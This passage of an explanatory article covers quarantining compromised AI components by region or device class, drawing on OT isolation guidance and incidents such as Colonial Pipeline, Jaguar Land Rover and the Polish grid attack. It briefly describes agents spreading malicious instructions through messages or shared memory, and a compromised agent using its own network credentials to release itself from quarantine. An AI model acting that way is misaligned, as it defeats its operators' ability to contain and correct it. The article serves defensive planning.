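# Quarantining compromised AI components by region and device class without disrupting unrelated services

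## What quarantine by region and by device class means

Quarantining a component of a networked system means disconnecting it when it may have escaped its operator's control, and keeping it disconnected until someone has checked it. Deciding what to quarantine is hard when one operator runs many copies of the same component in many places, because a weakness in one copy may be present in all of them. For example, suppose a water company uses the same learned model, on the same hardware, to set pump speeds in forty-one cities, and its engineers discover that the controller in one city is obeying commands the company never sent. They can disconnect that controller, everything on that city's network, or all forty-one controllers, and they have to decide before they know how the intruder got in.

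Here, an AI component is a learned model, or an agent built on one (a program in which the model chooses and carries out actions), together with the software and credentials it uses to act. A component is compromised when it no longer acts only as its operator authorized. An attacker, a poisoned update or the component's own unauthorized behaviour may have caused this. Quarantining a component means cutting its connections, suspending its authority to act or stopping it until the operator has checked it. Industrial guidance mostly calls this isolation. The scope of a quarantine is the set of components it covers.

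An operator can set that scope by region or by device class. A region consists of components that share a place or the local network serving it. A device class consists of components that share a make, hardware, software version, model version or credential, wherever they are. One device class in one region is a cell, the smallest unit of scope. If the water company also runs leak detectors and smart meters in every city, it has three classes, 41 regions and 123 cells. Disconnecting the one controller covers one cell. Quarantining the city covers three cells, quarantining the whole controller class covers 41, and doing both covers 43.

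In real fleets, several cells of this grid often rely on a shared dependency, such as a login service, a carrier network or a model hosted in a distant data centre. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists the common ones in operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They include identity and name services, certificates, clock synchronization, backups, storage and routing equipment. An operator who cuts a city off from the company's login service may lock out the city's own engineers.

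### The two errors

If the quarantine's scope is too narrow, the compromise continues in the components left outside it, while too wide a scope causes collateral disruption by harming services that were never compromised. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner departments, warns that aggressive isolation of operational technology can interrupt critical processes and even cause safety incidents, so the operator should weigh the disruption against the risk of continued compromise. It adds that security staff need the plant's operators to tell them which functions can run in isolation, and for how long. Isolation that does little harm in the first hour may do a great deal by the third day. An operator with estimates of both harms can compare them numerically.

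The two errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Customers call the company when a quarantine that is too wide cuts off their water, but there may be no sign at all that a quarantine is too narrow. CISA describes attackers who use the plant's own tools and legitimate commands, a technique known as living off the land, which makes their activity hard to tell from normal operation. An operator who judges a quarantine by the complaints it causes will therefore tend to make it too narrow.

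### How the route of spread shapes the cut

Quarantine by region suits compromises that spread between connected machines at one location. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives two examples. An infected laptop plugged into a production network can pass malware to the machines around it, and a contractor with remote access to one device on a flat network (one without internal barriers) can reach all the others. In both cases, the neighbouring equipment is in danger whatever its make, while an identical controller in another city is safe as long as no link connects the two sites.

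Physical proximity can matter even without a shared network. Medtronic (2022) found through its own testing that a stranger could gain access to some of its insulin pumps, but only from nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with another device, and never over the internet. This finding doesn't show that one pump can infect another, so the argument for regional quarantine of AI components that spread between devices by proximity still rests on analogy.

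Other compromises spread through something the devices share. A poisoned update reaches every device that takes updates from the same vendor, and a stolen credential opens every device that accepts it, wherever those devices are. CISA lists both among the routes attackers have used. If the water company's intruder came in through the controller's update service, quarantining one city would leave forty controllers exposed and needlessly switch off that city's leak detectors. Quarantine by device class suits this case, and also a fault in the model itself, since every copy of that version carries the fault.

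It can take some work to identify every device in a class. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warned that an outsider could remotely control certain bedside monitors. The monitors are ordinary electronics, and the FDA knew of no attack on them. CISA reported in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* that one of the flaws, which exposes patient data, existed in every firmware version it had analysed, so a hospital could not exempt newer units from quarantine. The Epsimed MN-120 is a relabelled Contec CMS8000, so a search of the inventory for "Contec" would have missed it.

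The FDA also warned that an attacker might exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a given network at once. Those monitors form a cell, meaning one device class on one network. The weakness affected the class everywhere, and a single attack could compromise a hospital's whole cell. Dark Reading reported that researchers at the security company Claroty disputed part of the diagnosis and thought the supposed backdoor was more likely insecure design. This makes little difference to the scope of the quarantine, since the same monitors are at risk either way.

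Neither quarantine by region nor quarantine by device class is enough when the compromised component is a shared dependency. The NCSC tells organizations with many sites to prepare a large-scale isolation plan in addition to the plan for each site, in case an attacker compromises a central component and can move from it to every site. The plan should name the data flows that must continue during isolation because losing them would create unsafe conditions or cause damage on a national scale.

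### Three strengths of quarantine

After choosing which components to quarantine, the operator must decide how much of each one's function to disable. The mildest measure is to cut the command link, the channel through which a device receives outside instructions and updates, while the device keeps working. For the patient monitors, the FDA mainly advised staff to unplug the network cable, disable any wireless connection, and read the vital signs at the bedside. Stopping every monitor would have deprived patients of a working instrument even where a nurse could watch them in person. Where care depended on remote viewing, or staff could not disable the wireless link, the FDA advised them to unplug the monitor and find another. The advice therefore differed within one device class, depending on how each unit was used. The manufacturer's later patch made the milder measure permanent by removing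 the monitors' networking functions.

A second measure removes a component's authority to take some actions and leaves the rest. Medtronic's pumps had a feature called Remote Bolus, which let a linked device order a dose of insulin. Medtronic told all patients with the affected pumps to turn the feature off and keep using the pump, and the FDA's recall entry includes the same instruction. The company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Switching off the pump instead would have deprived patients of insulin, one of the harms an attacker could cause, and a lack of insulin can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. Even turning off the one feature had a drawback. On one model, patients had to leave the pump's automatic mode to reach the setting, and then switch the mode on again.

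This second measure is probably the most useful one for AI components, because they often sit on top of older control equipment that can work without them. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), agencies from seven countries advise operators to make sure every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. They want the operator, rather than the vendor, to control the disabling of AI features, and incident plans to cover how staff would bypass or replace the AI system. In the water company's case, the pumps would keep running under fixed rules while the model could no longer control them. This works only if the fixed rules still exist and someone remembers how to run the plant on them. It also depends on knowing which actions were the model's, so the agencies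 recommend that logs record the AI under its own identity, distinct from human users and other machines.

The strongest measure is to stop the device. CISA gives the example of an attacker who has reached a plant's safety network, where a deliberate shutdown is right because it limits the harm to financial loss. In CISA's contrasting example, the compromised engineering workstation has no connection to the rest of the plant, and the owner may reasonably continue operating. Whether stopping is safe depends on the device's safe state, the condition it enters when it loses its command link or is ordered to stop. This state can still be dangerous, as when a robotaxi halts in moving traffic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that each sector has its own safety states and procedures, so an operator with several device classes needs to decide whether stopping is safe for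 each class before an incident.

### Zones and conduits

An operator can isolate part of a network precisely only if the network has boundaries where traffic can be blocked. In industry, the usual method for creating these boundaries comes from IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. The method divides a plant into zones and conduits. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, describes a zone as a group of equipment with the same security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements, according to ISA (2020), the American edition of the relevant part of the standard. All traffic between zones should pass through conduits, where the operator can inspect, restrict or block it.

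Under the standard, the owner first defines the system under consideration, then partitions it into zones and conduits, assesses the risk to each, sets a target security level for each and documents the resulting requirements. The IEC, the international body behind the standard, describes a zone as a grouping based on risk, so a zone is neither a region nor a device class. A city's pump controls might form one zone and its leak detectors another, even if they share a building, because a hijacked pump can do more damage than a hijacked detector.

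Both kinds of cut nevertheless become possible once the zones exist. To isolate a region, the water company closes the conduits that lead into that city's zones. To isolate a class, it closes one kind of conduit, such as the controller vendor's update link, in all forty-one cities. The practical difficulty is finding every conduit, since one forgotten maintenance line leaves the zone open. A zone can have several conduits, and the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance notes that a single industrial controller can easily connect to ten or more. The NCSC says that the operator of a site with a flat network can do little except remove all its external connections, whereas a site with good internal controls can revoke one compromised contractor's access and keep the others connected.

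Zones do not guarantee containment. CISA notes that people bridge air gaps (where networks have no connection between them) and misconfigure the software that keeps networks apart. It recommends designing each zone to keep its critical functions running without outside networks, which also makes cutting the zone off less disruptive.

This scheme is harder to apply to AI agents, because much of what passes between them does not look like a connection on a network diagram. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents built on large language models and sorts the failures by five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. A compromised agent can send malicious instructions to others in an ordinary message or leave them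 in a memory that several agents read. In the terms used here, the message channel is a conduit and the memory is a shared dependency. The survey describes the problem and proposed defences, but does not test whether cutting off agents by region or by class would contain an outbreak.

### How far the evidence reaches

Standards and government guidance contain expert advice, which is weaker evidence than records of what happened when operators followed it. The monitor and pump cases involved known weaknesses but no known attack, and no AI component was under attack. None of this evidence includes a case in which an attacker took over an AI-controlled fleet and the operator isolated it by region or by class, though the public record may contain one.

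An attack in March 2026 comes closer, although it struck software rather than a fleet of controllers. LiteLLM is a library that programs use to reach AI models from many providers. Attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index where programmers download Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about forty minutes before PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, noted the same evening that the malicious versions were gone and the quarantine had been lifted.

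Region played no part in this. The affected class was narrower than the product. People who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were unaffected because that image fixes the exact version of each library it uses and did not rely on the poisoned ones. The quarantine was quick, yet PyPI (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions during the attack. This is not a count of infected machines, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but blocking new downloads did not affect the copies already installed. Those copies stole credentials, and PyPI describes how the attackers use stolen publishing credentials to poison further packages. A quarantine limited to the two bad versions of LiteLLM would have missed anything those credentials gave access to.

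## From total shutdown to isolation in steps

Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 both responded to an attack on their business computers by stopping most of their operations, including parts that nobody had shown to be compromised. Neither attack involved an AI component, but the operator of a hijacked AI model would have the same difficulty in the first hour, when nobody knows how far the intruder has got.

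### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel along 5,500 miles of pipeline from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. It supplied nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before five in the morning on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's IT network. A criminal group called DarkSide had broken into the network and encrypted it.

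Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount (2021), described the shutdown in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs*. The employee told the control centre supervisor, who ordered the whole pipeline shut down. Staff began closing it at about 5:55 and confirmed at 6:10 that it had all stopped. This cut off about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

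Blount said the staff wanted to keep the malware from spreading to the network that controls the pipeline, "if it had not already", and that they did not know where the attack had started or how far it extended. Everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to the field operators, had authority to stop work if they thought the safety of the company's systems was at risk. That rule probably explains why the shutdown was so fast, but Blount mentions no partial shutdown that the supervisor could have ordered instead.

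Colonial also could not easily have shut down less of its operation, because it relied on machines that DarkSide had encrypted. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount said the company spent the first week restoring the IT systems it needed to run the pipeline safely. Even if someone had proved at six o'clock that the control network was clean, Colonial might not have been able to run the pipeline normally.

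To keep malware out of a control network, staff have to cut the links that lead into it. Stopping the fuel only limits the damage a hijacked controller could do in the meantime. Blount treats the two steps as one measure and credits it with preventing the malware from spreading. That is hard to confirm from his testimony, since DarkSide may never have tried to enter the control network, and Blount had an obvious interest in defending his staff's decision.

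Within hours, Colonial had some local lines running under manual control. While employees could not see the pipeline's control systems, they collected readings along it by hand. They also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it. The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, five and a half days after the shutdown.

Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, on 8 May, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 bitcoin. The decryption tool Colonial received worked imperfectly, and a month after the attack the company was still restoring seven finance systems. The ransom is a poor measure of the harm the shutdown caused, much of which fell on people with no connection to the compromised computers. Drivers panic-bought fuel, prices rose and many filling stations ran out.

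### Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025

In late August 2025, intruders attacked the internal IT environment of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, according to Insurance Post's *Jaguar Land Rover hack now 'costliest in UK history'*, and the company halted manufacturing worldwide. JLR wrote in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, that it had shut down its own systems as a precaution and that production and retail were severely disrupted.

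JLR has given no account as detailed as Blount's of why it stopped so much. AP's *Jaguar Land Rover says a shutdown will continue* (2025) noted on 23 September that the company had disclosed little about the attack. JLR's September statement refers to restarting "our global applications", which suggests that plants in several countries, and perhaps the retail business, ran on the same software. If so, JLR could not have cut off one country's plants while the others kept building cars. This inference rests on two words in a press statement and may be wrong.

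The shutdown lasted much longer than Colonial's. On 23 September JLR extended the pause in production to 1 October to plan a phased restart, and on 29 September it announced that some sections of manufacturing would resume within days. British production stopped for five weeks, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, with full recovery not expected until January 2026. Retailers stayed open, but one customer quoted in Claims Journal's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025) said the dealer had admitted to not knowing where the car was.

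The best-known estimate of the cost, £1.9 billion, comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents by their cost and the number of people affected. BusinessCloud reports a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending on how quickly JLR could restore its operations, and says the attack affected more than 5,000 British organizations. Most of the loss came from cars that JLR did not build. *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) puts the normal output of JLR's British plants at around 1,000 cars a day. At that rate, five weeks without production means about 25,000 fewer cars, assuming a five-day week.

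The Centre's £1.9 billion estimate includes the cost of responding to an incident and rebuilding IT systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. JLR would have had to pay for those even after a narrow quarantine, so not all of the £1.9 billion resulted from quarantining too widely. The Centre published its estimate in October, before the recovery was complete. By then, suppliers were in enough trouble that the British government had guaranteed a £1.5 billion emergency loan so that JLR could pay them. Experts told Claims Journal that the guarantee might limit the fallout but might also discourage other companies from spending on security.

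### The argument for stopping everything

Blount told the senators that bringing the whole system down was the surest way to contain the damage, because nobody knew the attack's origin or scope. This argument is serious because an operator who doesn't know where the intruder is may draw a boundary that leaves the intruder on the side that keeps running. A total shutdown is the only choice that doesn't require this knowledge. It also tends to cause little disruption in the first hours, while filling stations still have fuel and dealers still have cars on the lot, whereas a hijacked pipeline controller could cause a spill in minutes.

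The argument for a total shutdown weakens with time. Stocks run down, so each further day is more expensive than the last, and investigators gradually learn where the intruder has been. An operator who starts with a total shutdown should therefore expect to narrow it in stages. Colonial began to do this on the first day, when it put some local lines under manual control. JLR took weeks to restart, though an outsider can't tell how much of that was due to caution and how much to rebuilding damaged systems.

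How much an operator knows when it discovers an attack also depends on its earlier preparation. If Colonial had built and tested a barrier between its office and control networks, its staff would have had some reason to trust the control network. Even then, they could have kept the pipeline running only if it could operate without the office computers.

### Preparing a smaller cut

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* explains how an infrastructure operator can prepare to isolate its vital systems and keep them running while isolated. The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the guidance on 28 July 2026 with the United States and other partners. It contains recommendations and an invented example, but no record of how any operator fared after following the recommendations.

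The operator first identifies its vital systems, the smallest set of systems and networks that can still deliver the critical service. For a power company, these would include the substation controls but probably not the billing system. Next it identifies its critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and uses their needs to set a delivery target, in megawatts or gallons of water a day. This target affects the scope of a quarantine because it defines what counts as "still running". An isolated power plant that supplies every hospital may meet its target even if half the shops have no power. It misses the target if it cuts off the water works, even when running at 90 percent.

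The operator then groups its equipment by how critical and how exposed to attack it is, much like the zones in IEC 62443. It also maps every connection between the vital systems and anything else, including office systems, suppliers' remote access, cloud services, the internet and the networks of neighbouring utilities. For each connection, the operator records who owns each end, what information passes through it, how long the service can run without the connection and whom to call in an emergency. The neighbours need to take part in this planning, since cutting a link also affects the organization at the other end.

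The operator builds isolation points, the places where it can break a connection, only after that. The agencies distinguish separation from isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect one of them and carry on operating. The agencies treat separation as a prerequisite for physical isolation, but it is not enough, because a control network with its own switches may still need the office network to log its operators in.

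The last step is to write an isolation plan and test it. Staff should keep a printed copy, since they may need it when they cannot open the file.

### Five steps for a transmission company

CI Fortify illustrates such a plan with a fictitious electricity transmission company, which isolates its operational technology (OT) in five steps. The agencies want each company to set a trigger for every step in advance and link the triggers to its incident response plan, but don't supply them. The first two columns of the table below follow the guidance, and the other two illustrate what a company might write.

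| Step | What the company cuts | A possible trigger | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | A warning that attackers are exploiting the company's remote-access software | Engineers have to travel to the site |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | A stolen staff password | Office staff have to go to the control room |
| 3 | All connections between OT and other systems | Malware on an office computer | Office systems stop receiving live data, and OT loses any service they provide |
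| 4 | Lower-priority connections to the OT of peers, such as neighbouring utilities | An attack on a neighbouring utility | Some coordination moves to the telephone |
| 5 | Every remaining connection to OT and vital systems | An unexplained command at a substation | The company runs its equipment without outside data |

Most of the early steps do little harm. Step 1 requires some driving, but a company can keep it in force for weeks, so a warning is enough reason to take it. The company needs stronger evidence for step 5, which disrupts its dealings with everyone else on the grid. If it sets the triggers in advance, a night-shift supervisor doesn't have to weigh all this alone.

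Under this scheme, Colonial would have taken step 3 in response to the ransom note. Fuel would have kept moving if the intruder was still confined to the office network and the pipeline could run without the office systems, but neither was certain. If the malware had already reached the control network, step 3 would have separated the networks too late, leaving a compromised controller to manage the flow of fuel. The agencies present the graduated plan mainly as a way to remove paths into vital systems as the threat grows, and write only that it "may be effective in halting or hindering attacks". They insist that operators also build the capability for complete isolation.

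The five steps sort connections by importance rather than equipment by region or device class, but a company could combine the two approaches. If it runs three control districts and finds malware in the offices of one, it could take step 3 in that district and step 1 in the other two. Each district would need its own isolation points and its own copies of the services it uses, so that the other two do not depend on the one the company has cut off.

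### Dependencies that appear after the cut

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the directorate, wants operators to find and remove dependencies between vital systems and everything else before they need to isolate anything. This is difficult because a dependency may cause no trouble for years, so engineers may discover it only when they cut the connection.

A plant can lose its login service in this way because many companies keep all their staff accounts in one directory, usually Microsoft's Active Directory, on servers in the office network. Losing access to the domain name system (DNS), which translates machine names into network addresses, causes a similar problem. Programs that look for each other by name fail to connect, even though the machines and the cables between them still work.

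Clock problems take longer to appear. Machines in an isolated plant may lose the time signal they received from the office network or the internet, and their clocks then slowly drift apart. This makes it harder for engineers to put events from different logs in order, and machines whose clocks are far enough off may reject each other's security certificates. Certificates also expire, and the isolated machines may be unable to reach the server that renews them.

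Shared storage and virtualization, which lets one physical computer run several virtual machines, can make it impossible to isolate one system without disconnecting others. If a control server and a payroll server are virtual machines on the same host, staff cannot separate them by unplugging a cable, so they must either leave both connected or lose both. Storage shared by the plant and the office forces the same choice, and an intruder who encrypts it damages both sides at once.

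The Centre's list also includes the document system that holds configurations and firmware (the software built into a device). An operator who needs to rebuild a controller during isolation may find that the only copy of its settings is in the office. Operators also depend on people and supplies. In a national crisis, several operators will want the same contractors, incident responders and fuel deliveries at once, so each should check in advance which suppliers have promised it priority.

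A test can miss many of these problems if it covers only one system. Suppose the transmission company tests its substation controls by cutting their links to the office network. The controls keep working because they look up names through a server in the neighbouring energy management system, and that server passes the requests on to the office. In a real emergency the company would cut off both systems, and the lookups would fail in both. The Centre therefore recommends that operators periodically test the isolation of all their vital systems, rather than only one or a few.

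The length of a test also matters. Windows computers can often accept a recent user's password from memory when the login service is unreachable, and devices usually keep a network address for a set period before they have to renew it. An hour-long test might end before the stored passwords or network addresses expire. The agencies tell operators to consider how they would run in isolation for an extended period. A test lasting several days would show more, though it would cost more.

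### Barriers that an intruder can remove

Many companies divide their networks into virtual local area networks (VLANs), which exist only in the settings of a switch. Office computers and a plant's controllers can plug into the same switch, but it doesn't pass traffic between them. VLANs are cheap, work with almost any equipment and require no new cables.

The agencies nevertheless describe such administrative controls as "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from others, and accept them only as an interim measure. These controls are weak because an intruder who gets an administrator's password can join the two networks with a few commands, and an engineer can do the same by mistake. Some switches also copy VLAN settings to one another automatically, so one wrong change spreads across the network. VLAN separation failed in the attack on Polish power plants in December 2025.

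For operators who still depend on VLANs, the agencies recommend making them harder to defeat by setting them up by hand on only the devices that need them, and by managing the switches from dedicated computers in the most trusted part of the network. The agencies have similar reservations about software that configures a whole network from one place. Such software is efficient, but an attacker may exploit the gap between the policy that staff write and the settings that end up on each device.

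The same weakness could undo the quarantine of an AI agent. Companies may give agents credentials for managing networks or cloud services to automate routine administration. If a compromised agent's credentials can change the settings that quarantine it, the agent could release itself. The operator would have to revoke the credentials before applying the quarantine settings, or use a barrier that the agent cannot reach, such as an unplugged cable.

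### What isolation costs

An isolated system stops receiving security updates, so it becomes more vulnerable the longer it stays isolated. Its operator also loses some of the outside monitoring that might reveal an intruder already inside. Staff still need to move files in and out, and they often use USB sticks, which can also carry malware. Companies usually scan the sticks on a dedicated computer first, but that computer may also have stopped receiving updates.

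Two measures reduce these drawbacks. The first is a data diode, which lets data through in one direction only, so a plant can report its condition without accepting anything back. It does not suit every connection, because many programs expect a reply to each message, and the agencies warn that a badly deployed diode can harm operations. The second is to keep checking that the isolation holds, by inspecting the routes traffic could take and regularly trying to reach each network from the other, because someone who needs a file urgently may reconnect a cable and forget to mention it.

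The agencies concede that complete physical isolation of each site may also be impossible for an organization whose core operations depend on internet-facing services or on sites spread over a wide area. A pipeline company, for example, has to communicate with remote valves, often only over a telecom carrier's network. The agencies advise such operators to use dedicated fibres or wavelengths where they can, treat every carrier as potentially hostile, and encrypt all traffic with separate devices instead of relying on encryption built into the control equipment. These operators should also be able to rebuild their vital systems quickly.

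The agencies call this encryption a form of isolation, but it protects against less than unplugging a cable does. It stops the carrier, or someone who has broken into the carrier, from reading or altering commands. It doesn't help if the carrier's network fails, or if the intruder controls the computer that sends the commands, because the encryption then protects the intruder's commands too. A large fleet of AI-controlled devices is spread out and nearly always takes its instructions over public networks, so the strictest advice in CI Fortify suits a power station much better than a fleet.

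### Removing an AI load forecaster

An AI component inside a larger system can be easier to cut off than a site, provided the rest of the system can work without it. Suppose an island's electricity company uses an AI model, run on a supplier's computers, to forecast the next day's hourly demand. Scheduling software in the control room turns the forecast into a dispatch plan, which sets when each generator runs and at what output. One afternoon, the logs show that the forecaster's account has been changing the generators' output limits without authorization. Nobody knows whether someone has stolen the account's password or the supplier's latest update is at fault.

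A shutdown on Colonial's scale would black out the island. But if the company has prepared as CI Fortify advises, it knows the forecaster is not one of its vital systems, because the generators can run on any reasonable schedule, including one a person writes. It also has a list of the forecaster's connections: the meter readings sent to the supplier, the forecasts that come back, the supplier's maintenance link, and the forecaster's account on the company's login service.

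The control room first sets the scheduling software to reject the model's forecasts, which ends the model's legitimate influence over the generators. It then disables the account, closes the maintenance link, and restores the output limits from a saved copy. It also discards tomorrow's schedule, which relied on the compromised model's forecast. Stopping the outgoing meter readings is less urgent. The company might stop them too or, if they are not sensitive, keep sending them through a data diode so that investigators can see how the model responds.

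An operator then writes the schedule by hand, starting with demand on the same weekday last week and adjusting it for the weather. This is less accurate, so the company needs more spare generation. Suppose peak demand is 200 megawatts, and forecasts are typically wrong by 2 percent (4 megawatts) with the model and 5 percent (10 megawatts) with the operator. If the company keeps enough spare generation ready to cover three times the typical error, it needs 12 megawatts with the model and 30 without it. At $20 per megawatt per hour, the extra 18 megawatts cost $360 an hour, or $8,640 a day. These figures are invented, but a company could use its own to estimate, before any incident, what removing the model would cost.

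The manual schedule is less reliable in a heatwave, when last week's demand is a poor guide and the operator's typical error might double to 20 megawatts. Covering three times that error would take 60 megawatts of reserve, which the island may not have. The company might then have to disconnect some customers, using the delivery target it set for the hospital and the water works to decide who keeps their supply.

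The control room can act quickly only because it can disable the forecaster without the supplier's help, as the December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology recommend. Otherwise, the company would have to wait for the supplier, whose update may have caused the trouble.

As with the water company's controllers, the scope of the removal depends on the cause. If the same company uses the same forecaster on four similar islands, and investigators trace the fault to the supplier's update, the company should remove the forecaster on all four, at a total cost of about $34,560 a day. This quarantine by device class leaves every island's generators and other connections in place. If the cause is instead a password that works on only one island, the company can put the other three forecasters back into service.

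Hidden dependencies could still spoil this plan. The island's large battery may charge according to the same forecast, in which case it needs a separate schedule. The operator's spreadsheet may load last week's demand from an archive on the supplier's computers, which the company has just cut off. A drill on a mild spring day would probably expose both problems, and the company could switch the forecaster back on if the manual schedule proved badly wrong.

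## The December 2025 attack on Polish power plants

On 29 December 2025, an attacker destroyed control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland, tried to erase the computers of a large heat and power plant, and briefly stopped part of a smaller one. Investigators have reported no AI component among the targets. The case is relevant because the farms, like a fleet of AI controllers, are spread across a country and managed remotely. Investigators also traced in unusual detail how the attacker moved between two sites.

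The investigators work for CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers the farms, the large plant and a manufacturing company that the same attacker hit that day. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, adds the smaller plant, which took more than three months to analyse. The attacker wanted only to destroy, and asked for no ransom. The only AI involved was on the attacker's side. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of the file-destroying script used at the manufacturer. Britain and the EU have since blamed Centre 16 of Russia's security service, the FSB, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*.

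### The substation between a farm and the grid

A wind or solar farm sends its electricity to a substation called the grid connection point, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts for the distribution network. The company that runs this network, the distribution system operator, also monitors and controls the farm through the substation, which usually has no staff on site.

A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small industrial computer, reports the state of the substation and carries out the grid operator's commands. The substation also has protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults, and an operator computer that displays what the RTU reports. Converters called serial device servers connect equipment that doesn't use ordinary network cables. A cellular router often provides the main or backup link to the grid operator.

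The substation also has an internet gateway, which acts as a firewall and lets maintenance staff log in remotely through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. Each farm therefore had two command links, one for the grid operator and one for maintenance. The attacker came in through the maintenance link and destroyed the equipment at the end of the grid operator's link.

### One way into thirty farms

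At every affected farm, anyone on the internet could reach the gateway's VPN login, which required only a password. CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attacker got past it, because the attacker reset the gateways on the day of the attack and destroyed most of the evidence. For long periods, some gateways had vulnerabilities that would have let an outsider run programs on them. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many facilities, so one stolen password might have given access to several gateways.

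If that is what happened, the farms with the same password formed a device class. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* makes a similar point about standard configurations, which let an attacker repeat at one site what worked at another. Dragos sells security products for such sites, so it has an interest in the argument, but CERT Polska's findings about passwords support it.

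Many of the substations had internal networks divided into VLANs, software barriers that the agencies behind CI Fortify consider weak. The attacker had administrator rights on the gateway and probably used them to obtain an account with access to every segment. The attacker could also have gained that access by changing the gateway's settings. All the barriers inside a substation therefore depended on the gateway, the first device an intruder from the internet would reach.

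### Damage by device model

The attacker used a different method for each model of device. Most of the farms had Hitachi RTUs, which the attacker logged in to with a default account and loaded with corrupted firmware that made them restart endlessly. Newer versions of the RTU could check the firmware's digital signature before accepting it, but none of the affected farms had switched this check on. The check also had a flaw that could have let an attacker bypass it, which Hitachi fixed in a later version.

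Other farms had RTUs made by Mikronika. The attacker also used default credentials to access these, and deleted the files they needed to work. In two cases the attacker disabled protection relays through a default account that would have been inactive if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. At every farm, the attacker reset the serial device servers, changed their passwords and gave them unusable network addresses to slow repairs.

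Software seems to have done at least some of this work. It attacked devices in order of network address, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to the later addresses in that part of the network. A single device with a changed password may therefore have accidentally protected the devices after it, but operators can't rely on attack software stopping after one failure.

The operator computers provide the best evidence on device class. At some farms, these were Windows machines that ran Mikronika's display software and still had the administrator password set at installation. The attacker already knew this password and used it to run a wiper, a program that destroys files. On machines with a different administrator password, the attacker tried to break in but failed, and did no damage.

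The computers at risk were therefore those that shared a password, a smaller class than all the computers running the same software. Quarantining every computer with that software would have cut off some that the attacker could not enter. CERT Polska doesn't say how many machines were in each group, and an owner who changes a default password may take other precautions too, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it suggests that operators can divide a large class into smaller ones in advance by giving each device its own password, although the devices would still share any vulnerability in the software.

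An operator could apply both lessons to AI controllers. If all the controllers in a fleet share a password and accept a new model without checking who signed it, an intruder with that password can replace the model in every one. Separate passwords would slow the intruder down, and a signature check, if switched on, would block the replacement unless the intruder also had the signing key or found a flaw in the check.

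### Lost contact and uninterrupted generation

Once the RTUs had failed, grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms as intended, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attacker had enough access to put generation at risk as well. According to CERT Polska, even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish power system at the time. A larger attack might have been more dangerous. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), a study of solar equipment exposed to the internet, cites an estimate that a broader compromise in Poland could have removed more than a gigawatt at once.

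These farms stayed safe for the time being after losing the command link, because they could generate power without instructions from the grid operator. That is encouraging for anyone who might have to cut such links deliberately, but a farm that needed continuous instructions from a distant AI model and had no fixed rules to fall back on would not stay safe. Without the link, the grid operator also can't tell a farm to reduce its output when there is too much power on the network.

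The attack damaged the farms' end of the grid operators' links, but CERT Polska reports no intrusion into the operators' control systems. One possible reason is that Polish grid operators typically require communication with a grid connection point to pass through a serial link, using one of two protocols designed for remote control. This link carries mainly readings and commands, whereas an ordinary network connection can carry web pages, file transfers and remote desktop sessions, any of which an intruder could use to explore the computers at the other end. An intruder at the substation might send false readings over the serial link, but would find it much harder to log in to the control room's servers.

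CERT Polska says this arrangement makes an attacker less likely to enter the grid operator's network directly through a farm. It does not report that the attacker tried to do this and failed, so the link's effect in this attack is unproven.

### The large heat plant

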